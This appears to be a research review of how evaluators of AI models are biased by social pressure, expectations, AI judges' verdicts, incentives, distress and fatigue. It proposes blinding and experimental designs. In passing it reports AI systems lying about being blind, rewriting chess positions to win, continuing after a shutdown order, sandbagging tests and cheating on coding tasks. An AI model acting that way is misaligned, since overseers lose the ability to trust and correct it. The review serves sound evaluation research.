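Financial auditors often work with people who want a particular answer. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) reviews experiments on how this affects them. In the experiment most similar to telling evaluators to be suspicious, novice auditors rated the risk of a misstatement higher when a supervisor had said the team was not sensitive enough to signs of a problem than when the supervisor had said it was too sensitive.

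In one experiment, staff auditors signed off on a higher balance when a partner told them to accept a client's figure for an account with a serious error. Advice from a peer made no significant difference. In another experiment, with 65 partners who reviewed other teams' audits, a situation designed to create pressure to conform did not make them more likely to sign off.

Pressure from clients generally reduced the corrections that auditors proposed, but auditors who felt the pressure as intense proposed larger ones, and an intimidating client made auditors think more sceptically. Polite disagreement may therefore distort an auditor's judgement more than open bullying does. Auditors were usually more lenient when they had a financial reason to keep the client. Wang's review gives few sample sizes, so it is a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size.

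AI audits involve relationships similar to those in financial auditing. A developer that commissions an outside audit is the auditor's client, and an in-house red-teamer may report to a manager with a launch date to meet. AI evaluators could easily adopt financial auditing's rule that auditors should change an estimate when a challenge comes with sufficient evidence, and that a client's disagreement alone is not evidence.

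Wang tested whether AI agents keep to this rule. Nine language models, each acting for a junior colleague of the partner in charge, estimated account balances for a fictional manufacturer. The client had given two explanations for a shortfall but had documents for only one, so the evidence supported a figure halfway between the client's and the audit team's. A partner, a peer or the client's finance chief then called the estimate too high or too low without giving a reason. Across 6,480 trials, no model yielded significantly to the client's request for a lower figure, and only two yielded to the same request from the partner. When models yielded, they mostly moved towards the more cautious estimate. An added hint about a job or a promotion led most models to report the matter to someone more senior.

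These agents resisted the client better than people had in the earlier experiments, but they faced one mild message about a textbook case, and a safety auditor has no textbook figure to defend. The agents also tended to yield towards caution, so an AI auditor might flag more outputs after a manager calls it too lenient, even without new evidence of harm.

### Apes, chatbots and scheming

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that researchers' own strong expectations have distorted research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They compare the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

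Attempts to teach chimpanzees sign language looked successful for years. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped to prove the same with a chimpanzee called Nim, recorded every exchange and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a jumble of requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

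Summerfield and colleagues argue that work on scheming also relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has unclear theory and exaggerates its interpretations. In the best-known anecdote they cite, GPT-4 reportedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind. Accounts of the incident often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

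A broad definition can also lead evaluators to count an ordinary mistake as misconduct. In one study of AI models that cheated at chess, researchers counted unexpected moves as cheating because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though bad players make unexpected moves too. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position in 74 per cent of games, but are more doubtful about DeepSeek R1, which did so in 8 per cent.

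Their most useful suggestion is to keep the structure of an experiment but replace the threatening scenario with a harmless one. For example, a model told to finish a task at all costs might sometimes carry on after being ordered to shut down, which sounds like resistance to human control. A model might be just as inconsistent when it is told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell how much of their alarm comes from the story.

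One researcher behind several of the criticised papers welcomed the call for better controls but defended the use of single examples in red-teaming. If a developer says that a model always follows its rules, one clear violation disproves the claim, and the experimenter needs no control group. Controls are essential for estimating how often a model would misbehave in normal use. This is a good reply, provided that nobody later cites the example as evidence of frequency. The researcher also objected to the criticism of words such as "pretend" and "willing". Deception means causing someone to believe what the deceiver does not, so it is hard to define without mentioning beliefs.

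Summerfield and colleagues also expected the objection that researchers should accept weak evidence of scheming because it could be catastrophic. They answer that the stakes should not affect how anyone assesses the evidence. Both positions can be right. High stakes are a reason to act even when the probability of scheming is low, for example by delaying a release, but they do not raise that probability. An auditor can keep the stakes out of the assessment by reporting the probability and leaving others to set the threshold for action.

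Some later work has the controls the paper asked for. Anthropic re-ran its break-in transcripts to test whether a less worrying explanation fitted, and the results led to a more serious verdict. So evaluators can be sceptical of anecdotes without expecting models to be innocent.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, accept several of the criticisms and look for incidents outside the laboratory. They identified 698 scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 from more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, which suggests that growing interest in the subject does not explain the whole increase. Growing use of AI agents might explain more of it.

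Judging real incidents avoids the problem of contrived scenarios, but evaluators still have expectations. Users choose which transcripts to post, and many add a caption saying that the AI lied. Anyone who judges a captioned transcript has already read the accusation. A fair test would have some evaluators judge the same transcripts without captions, mixed with ordinary failures that nobody found sinister.

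### Why audits need innocent models

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a blind audit to test auditors. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found the objective.

This was good evidence that auditors can detect a hidden objective. It could not show how often they would wrongly report one, because the test included no model without a hidden objective. A team that treats every oddity as a clue does well when there is a hidden objective to find, but could also report one when there isn't.

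*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models, and again every model had a planted behaviour. An AI investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat and 58 per cent with the best tool. These figures are useful for comparing tools, but the scoring did not penalise wrong guesses. The whole set contained only 14 behaviours, so someone who had the list and picked ten at random would have succeeded 71 per cent of the time.

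False alarms matter a great deal when few models are guilty. Suppose an audit catches 80 per cent of guilty models and wrongly accuses 30 per cent of innocent ones. If one model in 20 is guilty, only about 12 per cent of the accused models would actually be guilty. A regulator could not work out that figure if the audit had been tested only on guilty models, because such a test doesn't measure the false-alarm rate.

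*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors on models that sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during a test, and on models that did not. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team of three or four people had 160 working hours to identify those two. The auditors wrongly judged that the other three were all sandbagging, each with more than 90 per cent confidence. They identified one of the sandbagging models but cleared the other, and recommended it as the only model fit to deploy.

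In a second phase, the auditors had 80 more hours and could also train the models. They correctly accused the model they had earlier cleared and dropped one false accusation, but they also lost confidence in the one correct accusation they had made in the first phase. That left two of their five verdicts correct.

Harmless oddities explain much of the first result. Some models that were not sandbagging used too many double negatives or switched languages while reasoning, because the opposing team had given them these habits to attract suspicion. Ordinary models would probably have produced fewer false alarms. The scoring rules also encouraged bold claims, since the auditors could win only by giving each sandbagging model a probability of at least 90 per cent. With only five models, someone tossing a coin for each would get one or none right about 19 per cent of the time. The exercise shows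 that skilled auditors who expect to find sandbagging can build a confident case against a model that is not doing it, but it does not establish how often this happens.

Automated auditors also respond to what they have read. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking, which here means a coding agent cheating on an impossible task. In Petri, one AI model invents scenarios to test another, and further models score the result. Scores ran from 1 to 10, and each condition had about 20 audits for each of four pairs of auditor and tested model.

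Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairs already scored close to the minimum. Giving the auditor records of the tested model's behaviour on a related benchmark raised scores in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that increase also appeared when the auditor read only the benchmark's abstract, apparently because it learned from the description of the cheating what kind of trap to set.

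The auditor wrote the scenarios and other models did the scoring, so the effect was on the search rather than the scoring, and the tested models may really have cheated more in the new scenarios. Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests, and the records made no difference when they framed reward hacking in another way. Two automated audits of one model are therefore comparable only if the auditors had the same reading material.

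### Scores and confident prose

Another cue is an existing score shown with the output. People tend to move their estimates towards a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Sashank Santhanam and colleagues studied this in 2020 with 77 crowdworkers who rated chatbot replies, and concluded that anchoring may have made the ratings more consistent.

Showing reviewers someone else's score can raise agreement without making their judgements more accurate. In the home-address example, the attacker gave the reply a 3 and the reviewers gave it 1, 2 and 3. If the form had shown them the attacker's score, the two lower ratings might have moved up to 3. All four scores would then agree and the attack would count as a success, although nobody had learned anything new about the address.

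The style of a reply is a cue that no form can hide. Hosking and colleagues (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and hid this instruction from the crowdworkers who checked the answers for errors. The researchers then checked a sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error:

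| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The confident answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers noticed the fewest errors in them, even though they had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Even if everything they flagged was a real error, they caught only about 9 per cent of the errors in confident answers, compared with up to 57 per cent in cautious ones.

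The exact figures are uncertain. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, and they knew what they were studying. The instructions also changed the content, making cautious answers shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. A better test would present identical claims in two tones. But these problems can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent.

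The study left out harmfulness because harmful answers were very rare, so it is only indirectly relevant to red-teaming. There, a confident tone could lead an evaluator to pass dangerous medical advice because it sounds professional, or to flag useless weapon instructions because they sound expert. Checking the facts before reading for tone would help in both cases.

Hosking and colleagues also found that people who had used a checklist of specific errors gave overall quality scores that depended more on those errors than the scores of people who had not seen the checklist. A checklist that mentions privacy first may similarly make a leaked address weigh more in the overall verdict. The organisers may want this extra weight, but if they did not intend it, it is a hidden bias.

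### When the AI judge goes first

Software now scores many outputs before anyone reads them, so reviewers may see an AI's verdict before forming their own. Experiments on red-teamers in this position are scarce, and some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The least experienced graded about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to about 46 per cent.

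An explanation from the AI may not help. Hosking and colleagues cite an experiment on fact-checking in which people relied too much on AI explanations that were convincing but wrong.

How much damage this does depends on how accurate the AI judge is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared four AI judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels. The labels covered four chatbots' replies to harmful requests, some sent plainly and others through automated attacks. People rated how far each reply complied on a scale from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges averaged below 60 per cent accuracy.

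The human labellers saw only replies that a fifth AI judge had flagged. They considered 1,437 of these harmful and 5,205 harmless, so that judge was wrong about 78 per cent of its flags. (The paper swaps the percentages for the two groups, but the counts and the size of the balanced sample show which is which.) This selection removed nearly all the flat refusals, which are the easiest replies to judge.

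It also explains how earlier studies could report high agreement with people. Suppose one judge flags 100 out of 1,000 replies and passes 900, nearly all of them refusals. If a second judge is correct on 55 per cent of the flagged replies and 98 per cent of the rest, its overall accuracy is about 94 per cent. The same judge could then be called "almost perfect" across all replies and "close to a coin flip" on the flagged ones. The lower figure is the relevant one for a human reviewer who reads only flagged replies.

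The four judges were specialised models from 2024 or earlier, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of the best models of late 2026. GPT-4o with written criteria already came fairly close to the human labels in the comparison by Wan and colleagues. But newer judges may still make the same mistakes as each other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that its judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously about a type of request and were consistently wrong.

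A simple calculation shows what reliance can do. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right about 80 per cent of replies, makes errors independently of the AI's, and gives in to the AI in half of the cases where they disagree:

| AI judge's accuracy | Reviewer alone | Reviewer after seeing AI verdict | Agreement with AI alone | Agreement after seeing verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 80% | 69% | 54% | 77% |
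| 90% | 80% | 85% | 74% | 87% |

Agreement rises sharply with both AI judges, although the better one improves the reviewer's labels and the poor one makes them worse. An organiser who saw only the final labels could not tell which had happened. The problem is worse when researchers use human labels to check AI judges, as they often do. If the labellers had seen the AI's verdicts, the poor judge would appear to be right 77 per cent of the time.

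### Blinding, staged disclosure and deciding first

The simplest protection is blinding, which here means hiding the maker's name, other people's scores and the AI's verdict. This takes some effort, because a chatbot may name itself in a reply or have a style that regular users recognise. Taylor and colleagues forbade their auditors to work out which original models they were testing, and required anyone who learned too much by accident to report it. They also ran a practice game first to look for gaps in the arrangement. Other organisers could copy all three measures with little effort.

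Hiding the AI's verdict is not enough if reviewers receive only flagged replies, because they know the software classified every one as harmful. The organisers can mix in replies that the software passed and keep the proportion secret. This adds reading time, but it also shows how many harmful replies the software misses.

Blinding goes wrong when it hides facts the evaluator needs. Staged disclosure avoids this by revealing information in steps and recording a verdict at each one. In the home address example, a reviewer would first see only the conversation and record whether the reply contains an address and how harmful it seems. The reviewer would then learn who uses the service, and finally what the AI judge decided and why. If the verdict changes when the reviewer learns who the users are, the new facts may justify the change. If it changes when the reviewer sees the AI's verdict, the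 reviewer should have to name something in the reply that they had missed and the AI's explanation included, which is a version of the financial auditors' rule about evidence.

Evaluators who record a verdict before seeing the AI's may defend the answer they have already given. An evaluator who wrote "acceptable" might dismiss a correct warning from the AI. Where mistakes are serious, a second person who has seen neither verdict could settle the remaining disagreements.

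Deciding first is also impractical for some material. Nobody can read millions of agent transcripts without help, and a person may never find the step that matters even in a single transcript of several hundred steps. The software could point to a few passages without giving a verdict on them, and include some harmless ones. The reviewer would still rely on the AI to select the passages but would reach their own conclusions about them. To check whether the software misses important passages, organisers would need people to read a small random sample of transcripts in full.

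None of these arrangements have been tested much directly in AI red-teaming. An organiser could start by showing reviewers the AI's verdict before they decide on a random half of the replies and after they decide on the other half, and by getting independent labels for all the replies. The replies the AI judges wrongly would be the most informative, and there should be enough of them to show whether reviewers notice the errors.

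## The adversarial role, distress and fatigue

Evaluators' mental state can also change their verdicts. A red-teamer who has spent an hour trying to extract a home address wants the attempt to have worked, may be upset by what the chatbot wrote, and is probably tired. Wanting to succeed should make them more willing to call an output harmful, whereas fatigue is more likely to make them overlook a house number in the output. Distress could make a reply seem worse than it is, or it could lead them to distrust their reaction and judge the reply acceptable.

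### Attackers who grade their own attacks

In the 2022 exercise by Ganguli and colleagues, agreement between raters (kappa) was 0.49 across the attacker and three reviewers, and 0.55 across the reviewers alone. Kappa for several raters is roughly an average over all pairs, and three of the six pairs included the attacker, so those three must have averaged about 0.43. Attackers therefore agreed with reviewers somewhat less than reviewers agreed with one another.

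Kappa measures how closely ratings match, not which are higher, so it doesn't show whether the attackers were too generous. The reviewers had another reason to agree with each other, since they were a small group from one freelance platform and shared a chat channel where they could ask questions and discuss interesting transcripts. Nearly all the attackers came from a different platform.

The choice of grader can affect a study's conclusions. The attackers' ratings in Ganguli and colleagues' study showed no clear link between a chatbot's size and how easy it was to attack, but an automated harm score showed chatbots trained on human feedback becoming harder to attack as they grew. The automated score wasn't an independent check, because the researchers had trained the scoring software on red-teamers' choices of the more harmful reply, then trained those same chatbots to do well on it.

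Attackers and independent raters disagreed more often about some submissions to a public contest. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) asked people to write innocent-sounding prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. For example, a prompt about spilled red paint might produce what looked like a bloody scene. Contestants competed for places on a leaderboard and a chance to publish their findings. Each prompt produced up to 12 images, and the contestant submitted one they considered harmful. Five professional raters with safety training then judged each submission.

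*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reused some of these submissions. In 36 per cent of its cases, the contestant had called the image unsafe but all five raters called it safe. The rate for the whole contest must have been lower, because the reused set contains a much larger share of disputed images. In roughly half of all the contest's submissions, at least four of the five raters seem to have agreed with the contestant.

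Even without a leaderboard, contestants would probably have rated their entries as more harmful than the raters did. They had picked the worst of a dozen images and could not submit one they considered safe, so the two groups could disagree only when raters judged an entry safe. The raters may also have missed some harms. Quaye and colleagues acknowledge that their 14 raters were probably much less diverse than the contestants.

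An organiser could distinguish these explanations by having red-teamers grade their own and each other's attacks, then comparing both sets of grades with outside reviewers' grades. A red-teamer who overrates all the attacks has a low threshold, while one who overrates only their own is probably influenced by having made them.

### Prizes and payment by results

Most of the attackers in the 2022 exercise earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, whether or not the attacks worked. Some responded by producing attacks quickly, for instance by reusing one sentence to request insulting names for many different groups. The pay gave them a reason to make more attacks but no direct reason to exaggerate their success, so the difference between 0.49 and 0.55 can't show what a prize for success would do.

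*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes such prizes. Its hypothetical developer pays contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for a higher risk score, and pays members of the public only when they get the model to fulfil a forbidden request. It also drops contractors who do much worse than the others. These rules are meant to keep red-teamers motivated, because half-hearted attacks make safeguards look stronger than they are. The rules make sense if someone else grades the attacks. If the contractors graded their own, the bonus would reward exaggeration, and dropping the low scorers would remove the strictest graders along with the weakest attackers.

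Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report security flaws, provide evidence that larger rewards improve what people find. In July 2024 Google roughly tripled the top rewards in one of its programmes. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) found in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* that the average number of confirmed flaws per month was about 37 per cent higher after the change, although the evidence that the larger rewards caused this overall rise is weak. The increase in high-value flaws was clearer, and came partly from experienced researchers who turned to more valuable targets and partly from a few very productive newcomers.

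When people report security flaws to Google for a reward, Google's own engineers decide whether each flaw is real and how much to pay for it. Most reports don't lead to any flaw for a product team to fix, so counting reports would greatly exaggerate how insecure the products are. Having someone other than the finder judge each report may matter even more in AI red-teaming, because an engineer can often reproduce a security flaw, while whether a reply is harmful is more often a matter of opinion, which leaves the finder more room for wishful thinking.

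The bounty programme described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses software, rather than the attackers, to grade answers. Participants look for a method that makes a protected model answer eight forbidden questions in detail. The software checks each answer against a list of key information and counts it as a success if it scores at least half as much as an answer from a model without safeguards. A method that succeeds on more than five of the eight questions counts as a high-risk vulnerability. Participants can't raise the result by grading generously, but they have a reason to look for answers that score well without being useful to a criminal.

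Red-teamers who work for the developer may have the opposite incentive. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that a company's own experts may have conflicting interests, and that confidentiality agreements may stop them from raising concerns in public. Their essay draws on the history of social media moderation and does not measure any effect on verdicts. The potential conflict is still a good reason to choose judges who gain nothing from either a successful attack or an on-time launch.

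### Distress during an attack

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured distress in people as they did red-teaming. They recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to people from prestigious universities in Seoul. Each participant had 45 minutes to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express this stereotype. They answered psychological questionnaires immediately before and after the task:

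| Measure | Change | Effect size (d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | < 0.001 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | < 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Regard for their group | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | | 0.241 |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | | 0.708 |

The effect size here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of people's individual changes. It measures how consistent the rise in distress was, but not how many points people moved on the scale from 0 to 100. If the changes follow a normal curve, a value of 1.08 means about 86 per cent of people would be more distressed afterwards.

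Five participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Participants described a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Some took the insults to be society's real opinion, because the chatbot was trained on so many people's writing. Yet most were willing to take part again, and 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short. Several were proud of their successful attacks even though the replies hurt them.

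The study had no control group, so the distress may have come from insults about the participants' own group, from offensive material of any kind, or from 45 minutes of hard mental work (participants rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10). The researchers also excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so the effect on people in general could be larger than the study found.

The reviewers hired by Ganguli and colleagues reported much less distress. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average ratings were 0.31 for feeling upset and 0.24 for afraid, compared with 1.73 for attentive. They could preview each conversation and skip it, and most were probably not reading insults about themselves. The survey was optional and received only 49 responses from a pool of 15 people, so it may have missed the most upset reviewers.

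For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or do red-teaming, and interviewed 22. They found problems with the workers' tools, performance targets, workplace support and career prospects. Only nine of the people surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming, so most of the evidence concerns other work. Surveys and interviews of this kind can describe the strain on workers, but they can't establish whether it changed their judgements.

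Red-teaming may add a strain that moderators usually don't face, because red-teamers often have to write as an abuser or a terrorist would. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants felt guilty about inventing discriminatory remarks or using other people's painful experiences. Actors also have to play people they despise, and the routines they use to leave a role behind might help red-teamers, though it's unclear how well.

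### Whether distress changes the verdict

Kim and colleagues' participants rated 52 of their 82 attempts as successful, 16 as unsuccessful and 14 as too ambiguous to judge. That is a success rate of 63 per cent, or 76 per cent without the ambiguous attempts. Only the participants graded the attempts, so we can't tell from the study whether these rates were too high.

The study also didn't test whether distress affected the ratings. The paper suggests a tension between success in exposing bias and participants' well-being, but the correlations it reports don't link the number of successful attacks to distress. Frustration with the task correlated with a rise in negative emotions at 0.54, which in a sample of 20 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.12 to 0.79. Even a strong correlation between distress and harm ratings would be hard to interpret, because a worse reply would both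 upset people more and deserve a higher rating.

The interviews suggest that distress could make evaluators either more or less likely to rate a reply as harmful. Participants often found a reply more harmful when it sounded like a real person. But when the chatbot used statistics to support the stereotype, many struggled to separate their feelings from the criteria and forced themselves to rate hurtful replies as safe. One participant described passively accepting discriminatory replies, and someone who begins to believe an insult may stop flagging it. Distress might therefore make some evaluators stricter and others more lenient, leaving the average rating unchanged.

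Distress can also be useful evidence. Kim and colleagues' participants used their discomfort to decide which replies to probe further. If a reply hurts the people it describes, that hurt is part of the harm, which may help explain why members of a targeted group sometimes rate harm higher than outsiders. However, distress is a poor test by itself. According to Gillespie and colleagues, the early rule for social media moderators was "Feel bad? Take it down". Moderators following that rule would leave up a dull list of steps for making a poison and remove an accurate account of a massacre.

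An evaluator should not, however, let distress from one output affect the verdict on the next. Psychologists have studied a similar question by making people feel disgust, for instance with a bad smell, before they judge unrelated wrongdoing. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled 50 such studies in 2015 and found that disgust made judgements very slightly harsher, but the effect disappeared once they allowed for unpublished negative results. In 2020, a group of laboratories repeated an experiment in which a bitter drink had seemed to make people judge more harshly, and found no effect. These results make it unwise to assume that distress affects later verdicts in red-teaming, but they don't rule it out, because a brief unpleasant taste is much milder than an hour of insults.

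### Repeated exposure

Months of exposure might make harmful material seem ordinary. *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (Spence and Bifulco, 2023) reports interviews with 11 moderators whose work included images of child sexual abuse. The moderators described intrusive thoughts, anxiety, cynicism and detachment, and some avoided children. The study did not measure the moderators' verdicts.

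A moderator who feels less can still judge accurately, just as a surgeon who no longer feels sick at the sight of a wound can still tell whether it is dangerous. Intrusive thoughts could even have the opposite effect to detachment, if they make a moderator quicker to see abuse in an innocent picture.

Researchers also have trouble measuring the mental health of people who do this work. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2025) examined 143 papers that validated psychological measures in related occupations. It found 12 measures that researchers could adapt, but also serious gaps in validity for the regions where many reviewers live. Unreliable measures make real relationships look weaker. For example, if distress and strictness had a true correlation of 0.4, but their measures had reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the observed correlation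 would be about 0.26.

Comparing experienced evaluators with new ones would not solve the problem, because people who find the work unbearable tend to leave, and those who stay may always have been calmer. Experienced evaluators may also pass a mildly offensive reply because they know how much worse replies can be. That could be sensible judgement or a contrast effect like the one Levari and colleagues found when the mix of items changed.

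### Fatigue and automatic labelling

Tired evaluators might start to give the same label without thinking. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, looked for this in three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. The students labelled sentiment, such as positive or negative, rather than harm. Agreement between the students, measured with a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 near the end. The increase was clear for two of the three students.

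This increase may have little to do with fatigue, because a change in the mix of tweets could have produced much of it even if the students had read every tweet carefully. If labels come in random order and pₖ is the share of label k, the average run is about 1 / (1 − Σpₖ²) labels long. The finished dataset was about 15 per cent positive, 42 per cent negative and 43 per cent neutral, so the average run would be 1.6 by chance alone. For a batch with 5 per cent positive, 45 per cent negative and 50 per cent neutral tweets, it would be 1.8.

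Speed didn't explain the fall in agreement. The students worked faster over time, but the largest increase in speed came while agreement was still high, and they took about as long over tweets they disagreed on as over the others. The time between the first and last student's label was a much better predictor:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
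| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who worked at the same time had similar energy levels and interpreted difficult cases in similar ways. Three people who label the same tweet within a minute of one another may instead be sitting together and talking. The students were supposed to work independently and could not see each other's labels in the software, but a kappa of 0.98 is remarkably high for a task on which they otherwise disagreed fairly often. If they did confer early on, the later fall in agreement is partly due to their stopping. Because the study had no independent correct answers, it can't show whether their accuracy fell.

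The later batches also coincided with university deadlines and exam preparation. That could have tired the students, but nobody measured their fatigue. It could also just have changed when they worked.

*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) reports that choosing annotators by their mood and fatigue reduces labelling errors. However, the annotators were simulated and programmed to be less accurate when tired, by 2 per cent in some tests and 4 per cent in others. The study therefore shows how an organiser could use information about fatigue if it affects people this way, but does not test whether fatigue has this effect.

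Laboratory tests of vigilance, in which people watch for rare signals such as an unusual movement on a dial, provide better evidence about fatigue. People usually miss more signals as time passes and recover some of their performance after a rest. Searching a long agent transcript for one unauthorised step is more like this task than deciding whether a short reply is offensive. Breaks may therefore improve accuracy more for people who read transcripts than for those who judge short replies.

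### Protecting workers and protecting verdicts

On the advice of people who had managed moderation work at technology companies, Ganguli and colleagues warned workers about the material, let them choose their own topics, and encouraged them to take breaks, limit their exposure and alternate with less harmful tasks. They paid reviewers by the hour to avoid the stress of quotas. Kim and colleagues limited the task to 45 minutes, promised full pay to anyone who stopped early, monitored participants for distress, and followed the task with a guided meditation and a discussion. These are sensible precautions, but neither study compared people who had a particular safeguard with people who did not.

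Some safeguards for reviewers, such as letting them preview and skip outputs, can distort results if organisers don't account for them. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and reviewers skip 30 of the harmful ones and 20 of the others, the measured rate will be 70 out of 950, or 7.4 per cent instead of 10, even if they judge the rest perfectly. Reviewers should remain free to skip, but organisers should record the skipped outputs and offer them to someone willing to read them.

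Short sessions can also make a chatbot look safer. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants struggled at first and improved after their first success, so a session that ends early may miss what a more practised attacker would find. Organisers who shorten sessions to protect people should use the same length for every chatbot they compare. If rotation takes the strictest evaluators off a distressing topic for a month, its measured harm rate may fall even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Mixing outputs from every chatbot into each evaluator's work prevents this from biasing the comparison.

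Kim and colleagues cite research on image moderation which found that showing pictures in greyscale reduced the burden on moderators without harming their judgement, but heavy blurring made risks harder to assess. Text has no obvious equivalent, because hiding the worst words may also hide the evidence reviewers need.

Software that warns of long runs of identical labels would also need adjusting for red-teaming. If 95 per cent of outputs are harmless, a careful evaluator's average run will be more than ten labels long, so a warning after five would go off constantly. Mixing in unmarked outputs with known answers is a better way to check whether someone is still paying attention.

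Separating attackers from judges has the clearest benefit for verdicts, because it removes the attacker's interest in the result. It does little to protect workers, since a second person has to read the material. The judge may also miss something the attacker understood, such as a coded insult. The attacker could explain the insult in a note that the judge reads only after recording a first verdict.

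Kim and colleagues also suggest giving red-teamers credit for finding good replies as well as for provoking insults. This might ease the strain of a task in which success means being insulted, and reduce the temptation to call a borderline reply harmful. But if the credit were equal, some people would accept the first polite refusal and stop attacking.

### An experiment on role, distress and judgement

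To test whether distress affects judgement, researchers need to upset people with one set of material and have them judge another. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a high rating reflects the evaluator's mood or the output.

Suppose researchers randomly assign volunteers to three groups. The first group tries to make a chatbot insult a social group they belong to. Each person in the second group is paired with someone in the first who belongs to the same social group, and reads that partner's transcripts at the same pace without writing anything. The third group tries to make a chatbot give wrong answers about geography, which should take similar effort but cause less distress. Everyone then judges the same 100 outputs on unrelated topics, such as leaked addresses. Outside experts have already established that half of these outputs are harmful.

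Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of attacking rather than only reading. Comparing the first and third would show the effect of upsetting material on people who had all been attacking. The researchers would measure distress before and after the task, and calculate each person's discernment (d′) and threshold (c) from their judgements. If thresholds have a standard deviation of 0.4 between people, about 63 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.2. An evaluator who normally flags 20 per cent of harmless outputs would flag 26 per cent after a shift of that size towards flagging. About 32 people per group would be enough if everyone also judged a similar set of outputs beforehand and their thresholds on the two occasions correlated at 0.7.

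The same experiment could test incentives and breaks, but it would need more people. Half of the attackers could receive a bonus for each success and the other half a flat fee, and all of them would grade both their own attacks and someone else's. Half of each group could rest for 20 minutes before judging the 100 outputs. Participants must be free to stop at any time, but the researchers should ask those who stop whether they would be willing to judge the outputs. The people who stop may be the most distressed, and dropping them from the analysis could hide the effect.

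Testing for desensitisation would need a longer study, which would again randomly assign working red-teamers, this time to several weeks of either mostly distressing or mostly ordinary material. Each week, the researchers would hide the same mix of known harmful and harmless outputs in everyone's work. If distress rose while discernment and thresholds stayed the same, organisers would still need to protect their workers, but would have no reason to discard the workers' labels.
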